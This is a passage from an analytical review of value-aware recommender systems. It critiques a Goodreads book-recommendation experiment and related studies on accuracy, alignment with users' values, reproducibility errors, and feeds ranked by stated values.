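| Ten romances | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| Seven romances, three action films | 5.8 | 2.37 |

The mixed list is 17% worse if one adds up the value of all the films, but about 15% better if the viewer will watch only one. The model includes no bonus for variety itself. The mixed list does better in the second case because an eighth romance adds little when the viewer probably already has a good one to watch, whereas a few action films give them something to watch on evenings when they want action.

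The best mix depends on how much films vary in quality. If quality is spread evenly up to a maximum, the ideal long list is about 60% romance. In the example, where very good films are rare, it is 70%. If a few films are vastly better than the rest, it can be 84% or more, because each extra romance might be one of those few. Accounting for what people can use favours some variety, but not always as much as the viewer's 70/30 split.

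Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people can want several genres at once, and most of their results concern long lists from which people use only a few items. Someone who scrolls through an entire feed is closer to the case where every item counts, in which the conflict returns. Standard metrics also differ in how many hits they count. The ten romances do better on recall, which counts every hit, while the mixed list has a better chance of scoring well on reciprocal rank, which counts only the first.

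The experimental evidence is mixed, as we would expect if some systems can still improve on both goals. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, combined an algorithm that favours accuracy with one that favours diversity. With the right balance, the combination improved both accuracy and diversity on three datasets. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) reports tests of a recommender with an adjustable balance between the two. Some tests showed the usual trade-off, but on two shopping datasets, one change in the setting improved both accuracy and diversity, and another worsened both.

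The argument for diversity applies only partly to personal values. A varied list helps Steck's viewer because it's uncertain what they want tonight. The same reasoning might support a list that covers several of a reader's values when it's unclear which one matters at the moment. It doesn't support a list chosen to serve one value at the expense of everything else the reader enjoys.

### Errors that spread through shared code

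Some of the code behind results on recommenders with several goals is also wrong. Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila (2026), in *Open Artifacts, Closed Research*, examined five papers on such recommenders, published from 2020 to 2025, that followed on from one another. Researchers had reused code and evaluation methods from earlier work, along with their logical and programming errors. The papers appeared to support one another because they shared these mistakes. KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a research project in Slovakia on building human values into recommenders, describes the result as "a false sense of progress".

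At least one of the five papers set out to check earlier results. Gavornik and colleagues distinguish reproducing a study (running its original code again) from replicating it (rebuilding the method independently). Reproduction will repeat a programming error, whereas replication has a good chance of exposing it. Convenient shared code may discourage teams from doing the extra work of replication. Gavornik and colleagues published their findings as a short abstract that doesn't list the individual errors or estimate their effect, so it is unclear how many of the five papers' conclusions would hold if the errors were corrected.

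Reimplementing a method can introduce errors. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, compared six unofficial versions of a popular recommender with the official one on five datasets and called their findings "alarming".

Other checks suggest that the problems extend well beyond work on multiple goals. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found that some studies let information from the test data leak into training, which makes a system look more accurate than it is. Published code often differed from the description in the paper, and the study could not confirm the claims of most papers it examined. It also found that researchers preferred to compare their systems with new or complex ones, even when simpler ones were stronger. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation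 Models* (2025) notes a similar problem in earlier research, where researchers often failed to tune the systems they compared with their own.

Researchers who tune the value-based model poorly may report a conflict between accuracy and value alignment that a better model would avoid. If they instead tune the ordinary ranker poorly, almost any change will seem to improve it, and they may attribute to users' values a gain in accuracy that a little more tuning would also have produced.

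## A test on book recommendations with four algorithms

Doting ran four common recommenders on the reading histories of about 17,700 people, with and without their value profiles. Doting then compared how well the recommendations matched each reader's values and predicted what the reader went on to read and like.

The ordinary recommenders matched readers' values weakly. Adding value profiles improved the match for three of the four, but two of those three became much less accurate. Doting concludes that alignment and accuracy consistently trade off, but the results support a weaker conclusion. Some of the gain in alignment may also have come from recommending the same popular books to more people.

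### The readers and their hidden choices

The reviews come from *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora* (2019), which gathered 1.38 million English reviews of 25,475 books from Goodreads. Every book and every reader has at least one review containing a spoiler, so the readers are not a random sample. The readers wrote more than 70 reviews each on average, which is plenty of text for a word count, but a lot of it probably describes plots.

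Doting describes a filter that keeps only readers with at least four reviews a year, because value scores were unstable below that level. But the published totals suggest the filter was much weaker, because it removed 1,219 readers and only 2,451 reviews, or about two reviews per reader. A minimum of four a year would also have removed someone who wrote ten reviews over five years, so the average would probably have been higher. A settings file in the appendix, from a preliminary run, requires four reviews in total, which fits these numbers. If the main experiment used the same rule, some value profiles are based on only four reviews.

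For each of the remaining 17,673 readers, Doting hid the latest 10% of reviews (about eight books on average) for the final test, used the 10% before that to choose settings, and trained the algorithms on the rest. Each algorithm then ranked the whole catalogue.

Doting built the value profiles from all of a reader's reviews, including reviews of the hidden books. If someone's last few books were about war, the words in those reviews had already influenced their profile when the algorithm tried to predict the books. A profile of ten numbers can't hold much information about individual titles, but any such leak should make the value-based versions look more accurate, not less.

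The lists' profiles are incomplete because about a fifth of the books have no description. Searching the Open Library catalogue reduced that share by less than one percentage point. If the missing descriptions are spread evenly, the profile of a ten-book list covers only about eight of its books.

### What the value profiles changed

The four ordinary recommenders had an average tau-b of 0.24, ranging from 0.13 for DeepFM to 0.29 for SASRec. The table shows the results when Doting added value profiles. BPRMF is the matrix factorisation model, and its row compares two versions, each trained for 70 epochs (passes through the data). NDCG@10 is NDCG over the top ten places.

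| Algorithm | Alignment (tau-b) | Change | Effect size (d) | NDCG@10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 → 0.327 | +21.5% | 0.23 | 0.0177 → 0.0096 | −45.8% |
| SASRec | 0.289 → 0.327 | +13.3% | 0.13 | 0.0250 → 0.0175 | −30.0% |
| BPRMF | 0.336 → 0.352 | +4.9% | 0.09 | 0.0105 → 0.0104 | −1.0% |
| DeepFM | 0.133 → 0.128 | −3.4% | −0.03 | 0.0036 → 0.0020 | −44.4% |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change in alignment divided by the standard deviation of the changes for individual readers. The thesis doesn't give d for this BPRMF comparison, but it can be calculated from the reported test statistic. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.23 means that about 59% of readers got a better-matching list and 41% got a worse one. For SASRec, the figures are about 55% and 45%.

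The changes also look modest when counted in pairs. After the change, the average UserKNN list had about 1.3 more of its 45 pairs in the reader's own order, ignoring ties. The gain was about 0.9 of a pair for SASRec and about 0.4 for BPRMF. All four changes in alignment are statistically significant, but with some 17,600 readers in the test, even a change as tiny as DeepFM's fall can be significant.

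Doting also looked for readers who consistently gained or lost. Of 17,591 readers, 1,356 got better-matching lists from all four value-based algorithms and 824 got worse ones from all four. If each result were a separate coin toss, each group would have about 1,100 readers. More readers gained every time than lost every time, as expected when gains are somewhat more common, but there is little sign that a reader who gained with one algorithm was more likely to gain with another. If the profiles carried reliable information about what suits particular people, more readers should have gained with all four.

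### Why the results do not show a consistent trade-off

DeepFM got worse on both accuracy and value alignment, so its results show no trade-off between them. The model was barely working even before users' values were added. It recommended less than 1% of the catalogue, and one novel, *Okay for Now*, appeared on 16,018 of its 17,591 lists. Doting suspects that the data were too sparse or the training too short. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how adding values would affect a version of the model that worked properly.

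In theory, UserKNN fits the claim best, but its loss of accuracy may come from a badly chosen fixed weight, α. The thesis doesn't state what α was, even in the appendix of tested settings, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or tell whether a smaller weight on users' values would have kept most of the accuracy. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary algorithm, so testing a few more settings would have produced a curve from the ordinary version to the value-based one.

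SASRec's result is harder to explain, because the model could have learned to give the profile no weight. One possible cause is poor tuning. Doting tuned the settings for each ordinary algorithm and then reused them for the value-based version. This favours the ordinary version.

BPRMF gained alignment with almost no loss of accuracy. Its NDCG@10 fell by 0.0001, but because both scores are rounded, the real fall could be anywhere from zero to about 2%. Its mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.6%. Doting tested only the changes in alignment for statistical significance, so it is unclear whether BPRMF's accuracy changed. The much larger falls for UserKNN and SASRec are unlikely to be due to chance.

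So two of the four algorithms gained alignment and lost a substantial amount of accuracy. For anyone choosing a system, even UserKNN's result isn't much of a dilemma:

| System | NDCG@10 | Alignment (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UserKNN | 0.0177 | 0.269 |
| UserKNN with values | 0.0096 | 0.327 |
| Ordinary BPRMF, 70 epochs | 0.0105 | 0.336 |
| BPRMF with values, 70 epochs | 0.0104 | 0.352 |

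Ordinary BPRMF beats UserKNN with value profiles on both accuracy and value alignment. For a system using ordinary UserKNN, switching to BPRMF would have improved alignment more than adding value profiles.

SASRec is missing from this comparison because its accuracy scores may be on a different scale. When there is only one hidden book, NDCG can't be lower than the reciprocal rank, since 1/log₂(i + 1) is never less than 1/i. When there are several hidden books and few hits, NDCG is usually lower. The other three algorithms have an NDCG lower than their mean reciprocal rank, but ordinary SASRec has an NDCG@10 of 0.0250 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.0158. The software may have tested SASRec on one hidden book at a time and the others on all of a reader's hidden books together. This wouldn't affect the comparison of SASRec with and without values, but the 0.0250 wouldn't show that SASRec is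 the most accurate of the four.

The accuracy scores also depend heavily on the software and its settings. An earlier study by Paparella and co-workers had reported an NDCG of 0.0984 for UserKNN on this dataset, more than five times Doting's NDCG@10 of 0.0177. Doting ran UserKNN again in another software package, with the settings from the earlier study's code, and got 0.0258. Doting considers this similar to the first result, but it is 46% higher, and the mean reciprocal rank was about two and a half times as high. Changing the package and settings made about as much difference as adding the value profiles, and most of the gap to the earlier study remains unexplained.

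### A BPRMF score that is probably wrong

Doting let each version of BPRMF train until it stopped improving, which took 20 epochs without values and 70 with them. Alignment appeared to rise by 31%, from 0.269 to 0.352. Doting suspected that the extra training was responsible and trained the version without values for 70 epochs as well. Its alignment rose to 0.336, which reduced the gain from values to 4.9%. Its NDCG@10 fell from 0.0109 after 20 epochs to 0.0105 after 70.

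If the starting figure of 0.269 is correct, longer training alone produced four fifths of the apparent gain, with little change in accuracy. That figure is doubtful, but checking the effect of longer training was good practice, and the second comparison is clearly the fairer one.

The thesis reports a gain of 0.083 in the first comparison, but its 95% confidence interval for that gain is 0.006 to 0.013. The test statistic doesn't fit a gain of 0.083 either. For both to be right, the changes for individual readers would need a standard deviation of about 1.9, which is hardly possible for a measure that runs from −1 to 1. The same calculation for UserKNN gives a standard deviation of 0.25. The interval and the test statistic are consistent with each other, and both imply a gain of only about 0.01.

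The average value scores of the recommended books suggest that the analysis may have mistakenly used UserKNN's lists twice, once under BPRMF's name. The scores for ordinary BPRMF and ordinary UserKNN differ by at most 0.0005 on each of the ten values, and their tau-b scores are 0.2690 and 0.2688. Yet UserKNN recommended 58% of the catalogue and BPRMF only 6%, so their lists can't have been nearly identical. The average value scores for the value-based versions of the two algorithms differ by up to 0.0066.

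If the 0.352 and the interval are both correct, ordinary BPRMF scored about 0.34 after 20 epochs. Longer training would then not have improved alignment, and the average for the four ordinary algorithms would be 0.26 instead of 0.24. Only the original output could show which figures are correct. The comparison at 70 epochs doesn't use the doubtful figure.

### Better matches or more popular books

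Value profiles also changed which books people saw. In this table, popularity is the average number of times a recommended book appears in the training data, and coverage is the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one reader. Unexpectedness measures how much the genres of the recommended books differ from those of books the reader already knows.

| Algorithm | Popularity | Coverage | Change in unexpectedness |
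|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 350 → 679 (+94%) | 58% → 39% | +59% |
| SASRec | 154 → 246 (+59%) | 89% → 48% | −51% |
| BPRMF, 70 epochs | 699 → 752 (+7%) | 30% → 27% | +4% |
| DeepFM | 131 → 98 (−25%) | 0.7% → 0.6% | −5% |

UserKNN had the largest rise in both popularity and alignment, followed by SASRec and then BPRMF, while DeepFM fell on both. Plotted against each other, the percentage changes lie almost on a straight line. With only four points, this could be chance, and the first BPRMF comparison doesn't fit, since popularity fell by 31% and alignment didn't fall. But the pattern raises the question of whether the lists suited their readers better or simply contained more bestsellers.

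Readers' lists became more alike when the algorithms used values. *The Fault in Our Stars* appeared in 670 UserKNN lists without values and 3,466 with them. The share of all places taken by the ten most recommended books rose from 4% to 12% for UserKNN and from 6% to 14% for SASRec.

Doting suggests that popular books may be safe matches for many value profiles. UserKNN could also recommend them for a simpler reason. If value similarity dominates its search for neighbours, the ten people it picks may have reading histories that overlap little with the reader's or with one another's. The books that several of them like will then mostly be ones that nearly everyone reads, such as *The Hunger Games*.

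Popular books could raise tau-b even if they suited nobody in particular. If obscure books are more likely to have a short description or none, a list of bestsellers would have more text, so its value profile would be less noisy and have fewer ties. Such a profile would tend to agree better with most readers' profiles, including those of people who never received the list. Doting doesn't report the length of the descriptions, so this is only a possibility.

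Giving each list to a randomly chosen reader would help settle this, but neither the main text nor the appendices include that test. They also don't include a test of recommending the same bestsellers to everyone.

DeepFM happens to provide a rough substitute. Ten books filled 71% of the places on its ordinary lists, so most readers received much the same recommendations. These lists still had an average tau-b of 0.13, half that of UserKNN, whose lists were far more personal. Nearly all of that 0.13 must come from what readers have in common.

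Giving everyone a single list with UserKNN's average profile might suit most people better than DeepFM's books did, without any knowledge of their individual values. The average UserKNN list puts 32 of the 45 pairs of values in the same order as the typical reader (the average of Doting's two groups), compared with 26 for the average DeepFM list.

Adding value profiles didn't clearly move the average list towards the typical reader. The number of matching pairs rose from 32 to 33 for UserKNN and fell from 34 to 32 for SASRec. But alignment can rise even if the average list stays the same. Suppose half of a system's lists are heavy on security and half are heavy on hedonism, and the average of the two suits most readers. If every reader then gets a list close to that average, many will get a better match, even though the lists are less personalized. The growing share of bestsellers is consistent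 with this, but we can't tell from the published averages whether it happened.

It is hard to guess how much of the alignment would remain after correcting for what readers have in common. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, people's profiles of what they wanted in a partner correlated at 0.73 with their own profiles 13 years later, and at 0.53 after the researchers removed the average profile. By contrast, the dictionary's scores for Facebook posts lost most of their agreement with people's survey answers after the same kind of correction.

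BPRMF's gain at equal training is the least likely to come from recommending more popular books, since its recommendations became only 7% more popular. It is also the smallest of the three gains.

### Doting's explanations and the limits of the data

Doting thinks the ordinary recommenders picked up readers' values from their choices. Even without values as an input, they recommended less unexpected books to readers with high benevolence scores, with a rank correlation of −0.29 for UserKNN and −0.19 for SASRec. They tended to recommend more unexpected books to readers with high stimulation scores. But high benevolence scores may only reflect a taste for romance, just as the war-novel reader's profile reflects a taste for war novels.

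Doting suggests that accuracy fell because value profiles introduce a second objective that conflicts with predicting choices. But the profiles were only an input, so noise, tuning and the unknown α are more likely causes. Doting also notes that earlier studies found gains in accuracy from values, but that they measured rating error, which can improve while rankings get worse.

The explanations are more convincing for novelty, the share of genres on a list that the reader had never tried. With values added, it rose from 4.4% to 7.6% for UserKNN and fell from 13% to 6% for SASRec. UserKNN with values can choose neighbours who share a reader's value profile but read different things, and their favourites bring in new genres. SASRec normally follows changes in what someone reads, and Doting thinks that a fixed value profile holds it back by pulling recommendations towards the reader's established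 tastes.

Doting also found that readers who scored high on power were more likely to get worse-matching lists after the change, while those who scored high on stimulation, universalism or hedonism tended to get better-matching ones. Doting attributes this to the dictionary. That is plausible for power, which is one of the three values for which word counts did not match people's survey answers.

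The dictionary missed some words because the program deleted punctuation without leaving a space. For example, "sweet/funny" became "sweetfunny", which is not in the dictionary. Doting repeated the UserKNN comparison with this fault corrected and found no substantial difference. The dictionary also misses misspelt words.

The larger limitation is that nobody asked these readers about their values or their recommendations. No public dataset that Doting knew of combines reading histories with self-reported values, so the experiment had to use the same word counts as both the input and the standard for judging the result. Doting proposes repeating the experiment with questionnaires instead of word counts, and testing whether real users notice any difference in their recommendations.

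## Studies of films, shopping and music in which values helped or hurt prediction

Most studies of films, shopping and music report that knowing users' values improves predictions. For books, however, Doting found that adding values made three of the four recommenders much less accurate. Doting attributes the disagreement to the earlier studies' use of rating error, which can improve while rankings get worse. But the studies also differ in how much history the systems had on each person and in how good the systems without values were, and these two differences explain more of the disagreement than the metric does.

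### Values compared with no history at all

For *Predicting Movie Genre Preferences from Personality and Values of Social Media Users* (2017), Mukta, Khan and colleagues collected an average of 1,575 tweets from each of 232 people who had accounts on both Twitter and the film site IMDb. They used Personality Insights, a service IBM has since discontinued, to score the tweets for personality traits, such as extraversion, and for five groups of values (Schwartz's four wider groups, plus hedonism). They then trained classifiers to use these scores to predict the genres of films that each person had rated at least 7 out of 10.

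Their measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. For drama, this is the chance that a randomly chosen drama gets a higher drama score than a randomly chosen film of another genre. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Information about the person | AUC | AUC of the baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 58.8% | 51.7% | 7.1 |
| Personality | 59.4% | 52.9% | 6.5 |
| Both | 63.4% | 56.2% | 7.2 |

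The baseline gives the most common answer for everyone. Because it ignores the person, it should score about 50% every time, and it is unclear why it reached 56.2% in the last row. Using both kinds of information produced the highest AUC but hardly increased the lead over the baseline.

An AUC of 58.8% is also a weak basis for a recommender. The value-based classifier for drama recognised 91% of the dramas, but it apparently labelled 81% of the other films as dramas too. The paper calls the 81% a true negative rate, but if the classifier had correctly rejected that many of the other films, its AUC would have to be well above the reported 63%.

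Even this modest success may partly reflect people's film histories rather than their values. The classifiers had 13,264 examples from only 232 people, or about 57 per person, and Mukta and colleagues appear to have divided the examples between training and testing without keeping each person's examples together. Hardly any two people will have the same five value scores, so a classifier could use the scores to identify someone whose other films were in the training data, and then predict from that person's history.

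The study's result supports only the claim that values inferred from tweets predict film genres slightly better than a method that uses no information about the person. The study didn't include a baseline that used each person's earlier genres, so it doesn't show whether values add anything to that history.

In *Personality-Based Recommendations*, Adamopoulos and a co-author also inferred people's traits, needs and values from social media, and found that these significantly improved recommendations on Amazon data. Doting cites a later film study by Khan and co-workers that also used tweets. From the few studies of this kind, Doting concludes that values make recommendations more effective only when combined with ratings.

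### Film recommendations with most of the ratings removed

Srivastava, Bala and Kumar (2017), in *Transfer Learning for Resolving Sparsity Problem in Recommender Systems*, did compare values with ratings. They took 95 Amazon reviewers and the 1,000 most-rated films, and predicted ratings with a neighbour-based form of collaborative filtering:

r̂ᵤᵢ = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵤᵥ (rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ wᵤᵥ.

Here r̄ᵤ is person u's average rating, the sums run over neighbours v who have rated film i, and wᵤᵥ is the similarity between u and v. If a neighbour who usually gives 3 stars gave this film 5, the prediction for u goes up.

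The ordinary version bases wᵤᵥ on how similarly two people rated the same films. The other version uses the similarity of their value scores, which Srivastava and colleagues obtained by running people's reviews through the same IBM service. Both versions predict from the neighbours' ratings, so values only affect who counts as a neighbour.

In the original data, 80% of the possible pairs of person and film had no rating. Srivastava and colleagues removed ratings in stages until 99% of pairs had none. With 95 people and 1,000 films, this reduced the average person's ratings from about 200 to 10. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five recommendations that were correct.

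| Ratings per person | RMSE, neighbours by ratings | RMSE, neighbours by values | Precision at 5, by ratings | Precision at 5, by values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.664 | 0.686 |
| 150 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| 20 | 1.305 | 1.137 | 0.257 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 1.486 | 1.229 | 0.070 | 0.380 |

With 50 or more ratings per person, the ordinary and value-based versions are nearly equally accurate. With 20 or fewer, the ordinary version becomes much less accurate, while the value-based one gets worse more slowly. Srivastava and colleagues report that using values reduced prediction error (RMSE) by 6% on average, but this average depends on which numbers of ratings per person they chose to test. They tested eight, and the three smallest account for more than four fifths of the total improvement.

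The ordinary version predicts poorly when people have rated few films, because most pairs have no film in common and their rating similarity is therefore zero. If ratings are spread evenly across the 1,000 films, two people who have each rated 200 will share about 40, while two people who have each rated 10 will share 0.1 on average. Value similarity can still be calculated for every pair, because everyone has all five value scores.

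But with so few ratings, values can hardly help to select good neighbours either. Ninety-five people with 10 ratings each provide only about one rating per film, so there is rarely a choice of neighbours. The value-based version may have done better only because it could use whatever rating existed. Srivastava and colleagues did not test a system that gave every neighbour the same weight, or one that recommended the films with the highest average ratings, though both could do the same without knowing anybody's values.

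The comparison was also uneven. Srivastava and colleagues seem to have computed the value scores from all of a person's reviews before they removed any ratings. At the lowest level, both versions had 10 ratings per person, but the value-based one also had a profile based on some 200 reviews. A real newcomer with 10 ratings will have written at most 10 reviews.

Some people, known as grey sheep, have such unusual tastes that they have few useful neighbours even after rating hundreds of films. Doting cites another study by Srivastava and colleagues that used values from Amazon reviews to identify them. Knowing their values could plausibly help grey sheep for the same reason that it helps newcomers, but identifying them is only a first step towards recommending something they like.

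### What a value profile is worth to a newcomer

A value profile should help most when the system has few ratings to combine it with. If the profile is as informative as m more ratings, and all the errors are independent, adding it to n ratings reduces the error variance by a share of

m/(n + m).

If a values profile gives as much information as five ratings, it halves the error variance for someone with five ratings, but reduces it by only 9% for someone with 50 and 2% for someone with 200. The same profile can therefore look valuable in one study and useless in another simply because users in the second have rated more items, even if both studies use the same metric and algorithm.

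Most of the evidence on new users concerns personality traits, which describe how people tend to behave, rather than values, which describe what they aim for. Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on personality-aware recommendation systems*, credit personality-aware recommenders with solving the problems of new users and sparse data. But *Exploring the value of personality in predicting rating behaviors*, a study of MovieLens users, notes that social scientists had found only small relationships between personality and the categories people prefer, and that recommenders had gained only "a little improvement" from personality. Manolios, Hanjalic and Liem (2019), in *The Influence of Personal Values on Music Taste*, similarly cite an analysis of 28 articles that concluded that personality alone is not a reliable guide to musical taste.

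These assessments are compatible, because a profile worth only a few ratings can still help someone who has none.

But a system can usually learn about a new user in other ways. Instead of asking them the 21 questions of the short Portrait Values Questionnaire, it could ask them to rate 21 films. If a value profile improves predictions as much as five ratings would, rating films is the better use of their time, at least for predicting which films they'll like. The case for values is stronger when the profile takes no extra effort from the user, for example because they agree to let a film site read their old posts, or when several services can use the same questionnaire.

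### Values inferred from the history itself

Language models can now infer values from what people read or watch, even if they have never written a review. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation*, tested this on news readers with an average of 94 articles each and film viewers with an average of 165 films. Their system, ZOOM, works in four steps:

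1. A language model summarises each item in the person's history.
2. Two "evaluators" read the summaries, one in the original order and one in random order. Each proposes lists of Schwartz values that the person seems to hold, using four different ways of generating text.
3. Two "supervisors", based on the small open models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, review the lists and debate them for up to three rounds.
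4. If the supervisors still disagree, another one decides.

Chen and colleagues then added the values to two recommenders that already use language models to represent items. They warn that attaching value numbers directly to the numbers that represent a user's tastes can reduce accuracy, because the value numbers may dominate or may not be comparable with the others. This could partly explain why Doting's SASRec, which did this, lost 30% of its NDCG, although ten numbers seem unlikely to dominate.

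Their alternative adds a penalty during training. The penalty is small when the numbers representing a user's tastes are similar to those representing the user's own values and different from those representing other people's values. Values are still an input and not a target, because the penalty changes how the model represents the user without requiring the recommended items to suit the user's values.

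Chen and colleagues report that ZOOM improved recommendations on both datasets, measured by NDCG and by how often the hidden item appeared near the top of the list. This is surprising because people with such long histories should have the least to gain, and even more so because the values come from those same histories and so contain no new information.

Accuracy could still improve. A language model contains general knowledge about stories, such as which plots are about loyalty or ambition, and may detect a pattern that the recommender missed. But the improvement would then come from better information about the items, and a summary of the person's favourite themes might work just as well as a list of values. The penalty could also help by making the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Researchers could check by replacing each person's values with a stranger's.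 If accuracy improved by as much, the person's own values could not be the cause.

The test also doesn't fit the purpose Chen and colleagues describe. In their example, a reader who values benevolence clicks by mistake on a report of a violent crime, and the reader's feed then fills with similar reports. A system that knew the reader's values could stop recommending them. But if the reader's hidden click was on another crime report, leaving that report out would lower the system's measured accuracy. The film test even counts every rated film as a success, including those the viewer gave one star.

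Personality research has produced a similar result. *Implicit acquisition of user personality for augmenting movie recommendations* describes a system that infers personality from people's behaviour on film sites. On two film datasets, it outperformed related methods on both rating prediction and ranking, so psychological profiles can improve rankings as well as reduce rating error. Like ZOOM, it needs a user's history, so it can't help new users.

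In *Can psychographics mitigate over-specialization in recommender-driven consumer markets?*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025) inferred personality and values from a large collection of reviews and simulated their effects on product recommendations. Both kinds of profile worked best when combined with users' ratings and preferences for variety. This is consistent with the idea that values can supplement a user's history but can't replace it.

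Huang and colleagues mainly studied whether recommendations concentrate on a few products. Re-ranking for diversity substantially reduced this concentration, and adding psychological profiles made the items on each list less alike. In the Goodreads experiment, by contrast, adding values led UserKNN and SASRec to recommend more bestsellers. Neither algorithm had a step that rewarded variety, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that developers who add values should explicitly design for variety if they want to avoid narrowing the range of recommendations.

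### Reasons for liking music, and time spent listening

Manolios and colleagues give a reason to expect only a loose link between values and choices. They interviewed 22 people using laddering, a marketing technique in which the interviewer asks what someone likes about a product, why that matters, and then why that reason matters. Each chain of answers is called a ladder, and some end in a personal value.

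The interviews produced 481 ladders, of which 37% reached a value. Another 50% stopped at a consequence, such as feeling a certain emotion, and 13% stopped at a feature of the music. Most ladders didn't reach a value even though the technique encourages people to keep explaining until they reach one, so people can have a clear taste in music without tracing it to anything they consider important in life.

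People can also like the same music for reasons tied to different values. Some participants liked music that relaxed them because they thought relaxing was healthy, which Manolios and colleagues linked to conservation. Others liked it because relaxing made them more efficient, which they linked to self-enhancement. A system that knew only these people's values might predict different tastes for them even though they could have identical playlists.

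People who valued openness to change tended to like varied and complex music, and those who valued self-transcendence tended to care about a song's message. But 15 of the 22 participants mentioned openness to change, the most common value, so it wouldn't distinguish most of them from one another. About half of the participants were students, which may explain why that value was so common.

Manolios and colleagues did not build a recommender. They also asked people what music they liked instead of recording what they played, because they expected stated tastes to reflect values more closely. Values may be less closely linked to actual listening, which an accuracy test would measure. They suggest that values could be most useful for recommending music outside someone's usual taste, since a person may accept an unfamiliar song if it serves something they care about. Such a recommendation would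 add little to a recommender's score in an offline test.

*Gamispotify* (2025) tested a music app that makes recommendations based on personal values. In the study of 32 participants, people spent four times as long in the app and played two and a half times as many songs as with an earlier published method. They also reported significantly higher satisfaction in surveys (p = 0.019).

These are by far the largest gains in engagement reported here, but the app also included a social network and game-like features. Games and social contact can keep people in an app whatever it recommends, and the surveys indicated that all three features increased people's motivation to use it. Isolating the effect of values would require comparing the app with an otherwise identical version that ignored them. The rise in satisfaction is more encouraging than the extra time, which could reflect compulsion,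 but the social and game-like features could also explain it. Neither result measures how well the app predicted people's choices, so *Gamispotify* is not evidence that values improve accuracy.

### Metric, history or baseline

The table compares the studies that did test prediction. The third column describes what the system without values had to work with.

| Study | Source of values | What the comparison system had | Measure | Result of using values |
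|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukta and colleagues | Tweets | Nothing about the person | AUC | 51.7% → 58.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, fewest ratings | Film reviews | 10 ratings per person | Precision at 5 | 0.07 → 0.38 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, all ratings | Film reviews | 200 ratings per person | Precision at 5 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Chen and colleagues | News and film histories | 94 articles or 165 films per person | NDCG, hit rate | Improved |
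| Doting, BPRMF | Book reviews | 78 reviews per person | NDCG | 0.0105 → 0.0104 |
| Doting, UserKNN | Book reviews | 78 reviews per person | NDCG | 0.0177 → 0.0096 |

The choice of metric doesn't explain much of the difference between studies' results. If earlier studies had found gains only because they measured rating error, values would have reduced that error without improving rankings. But when Srivastava and colleagues used all their ratings, values slightly increased the rating error and slightly improved the top five recommendations. Chen and colleagues also found that values improved rankings.

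The amount of history explains more if we measure it by how much a system can learn about someone's tastes without their values. Researchers often use the share of possible ratings that are missing, but a large catalogue makes that share high even when a system can learn a lot. Doting's data, with 99.7% missing, are even sparser than the most depleted version of the film data, so by that measure values should have helped a great deal. But Doting's system could search more than 17,000 readers, each with dozens of reviews, for people with similar histories. Srivastava and colleagues' system could search only 95 people, each with 10 ratings.

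The amount of history and the strength of the baseline are hard to separate, because a recommender with almost no usable history is a weak baseline, however good its algorithm. The largest gains came from comparisons with a rule that used no information about the person, or with a neighbour search that could not find enough neighbours. Where the ordinary system had plenty of data, the gains were small or negative. This is the best explanation for the difference between the older film studies and the Goodreads experiment, although UserKNN's loss is so large that its fixed weight on values probably contributed.

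ZOOM doesn't fit this explanation, because it improved capable recommenders that had long user histories. It differs from Doting's systems in how it infers values and in how it adds them to the model, and either difference could explain the result. Running both kinds of profile through the same recommender would separate the two. Repeating the test with 5, 50 and 200 items of history per person would show how quickly the benefit fades as history grows, and using strangers' values as a control would show how much of the benefit depends on the values being the user's own.

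## Experiments with feeds ordered by what users say they want

Offline tests can't show whether people benefit from a feed that follows their stated wishes, so several teams have given people such feeds and recorded what they noticed, chose and thought. People can often tell when a feed follows their values, although less often when it follows several at once. There is also some evidence that matching recommendations to people's ideals makes them feel better off, even though they click less. There is much less evidence from months of ordinary use.

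### Recognising a feed that follows one's values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their value-based ranking in two experiments in 2025. They made two feeds of 20 posts from each participant's "For You" feed on X. One feed kept X's order, and the other showed the posts with the highest weighted sum of values. Participants saw the two side by side, unlabelled and in random positions.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in the 57-item values questionnaire and then completed four rounds. In each round, the value feed promoted only one of the person's most strongly held values, and the person had to identify which feed reflected that value more. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 37% were right in all four rounds.

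Some values were much easier to spot than others. People picked the right feed in 90% of rounds for caring and 89% for equality, but only 62% for independent actions and 47% for respect, defined here as not upsetting others. Only 17 rounds tested respect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to understand, and that X's ranking may already favour posts about independence and novelty, so promoting those values changes the feed less.

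In the second experiment, 250 people set their own weights with sliders and watched their feed change. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Over four rounds with new posts, participants then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall.

These scores include lucky guesses. If people either recognise the feed or guess, and half of their guesses are right, the share of rounds in which they recognised it is twice the score, minus 100%. The table applies this correction. Its last two rows come from a smaller check with 69 people, in which a random shuffle replaced X's order.

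| What the value feed followed | Compared with | Right choices | Recognised, after removing guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | X's order | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider | X's order | 72.6% | 45% |
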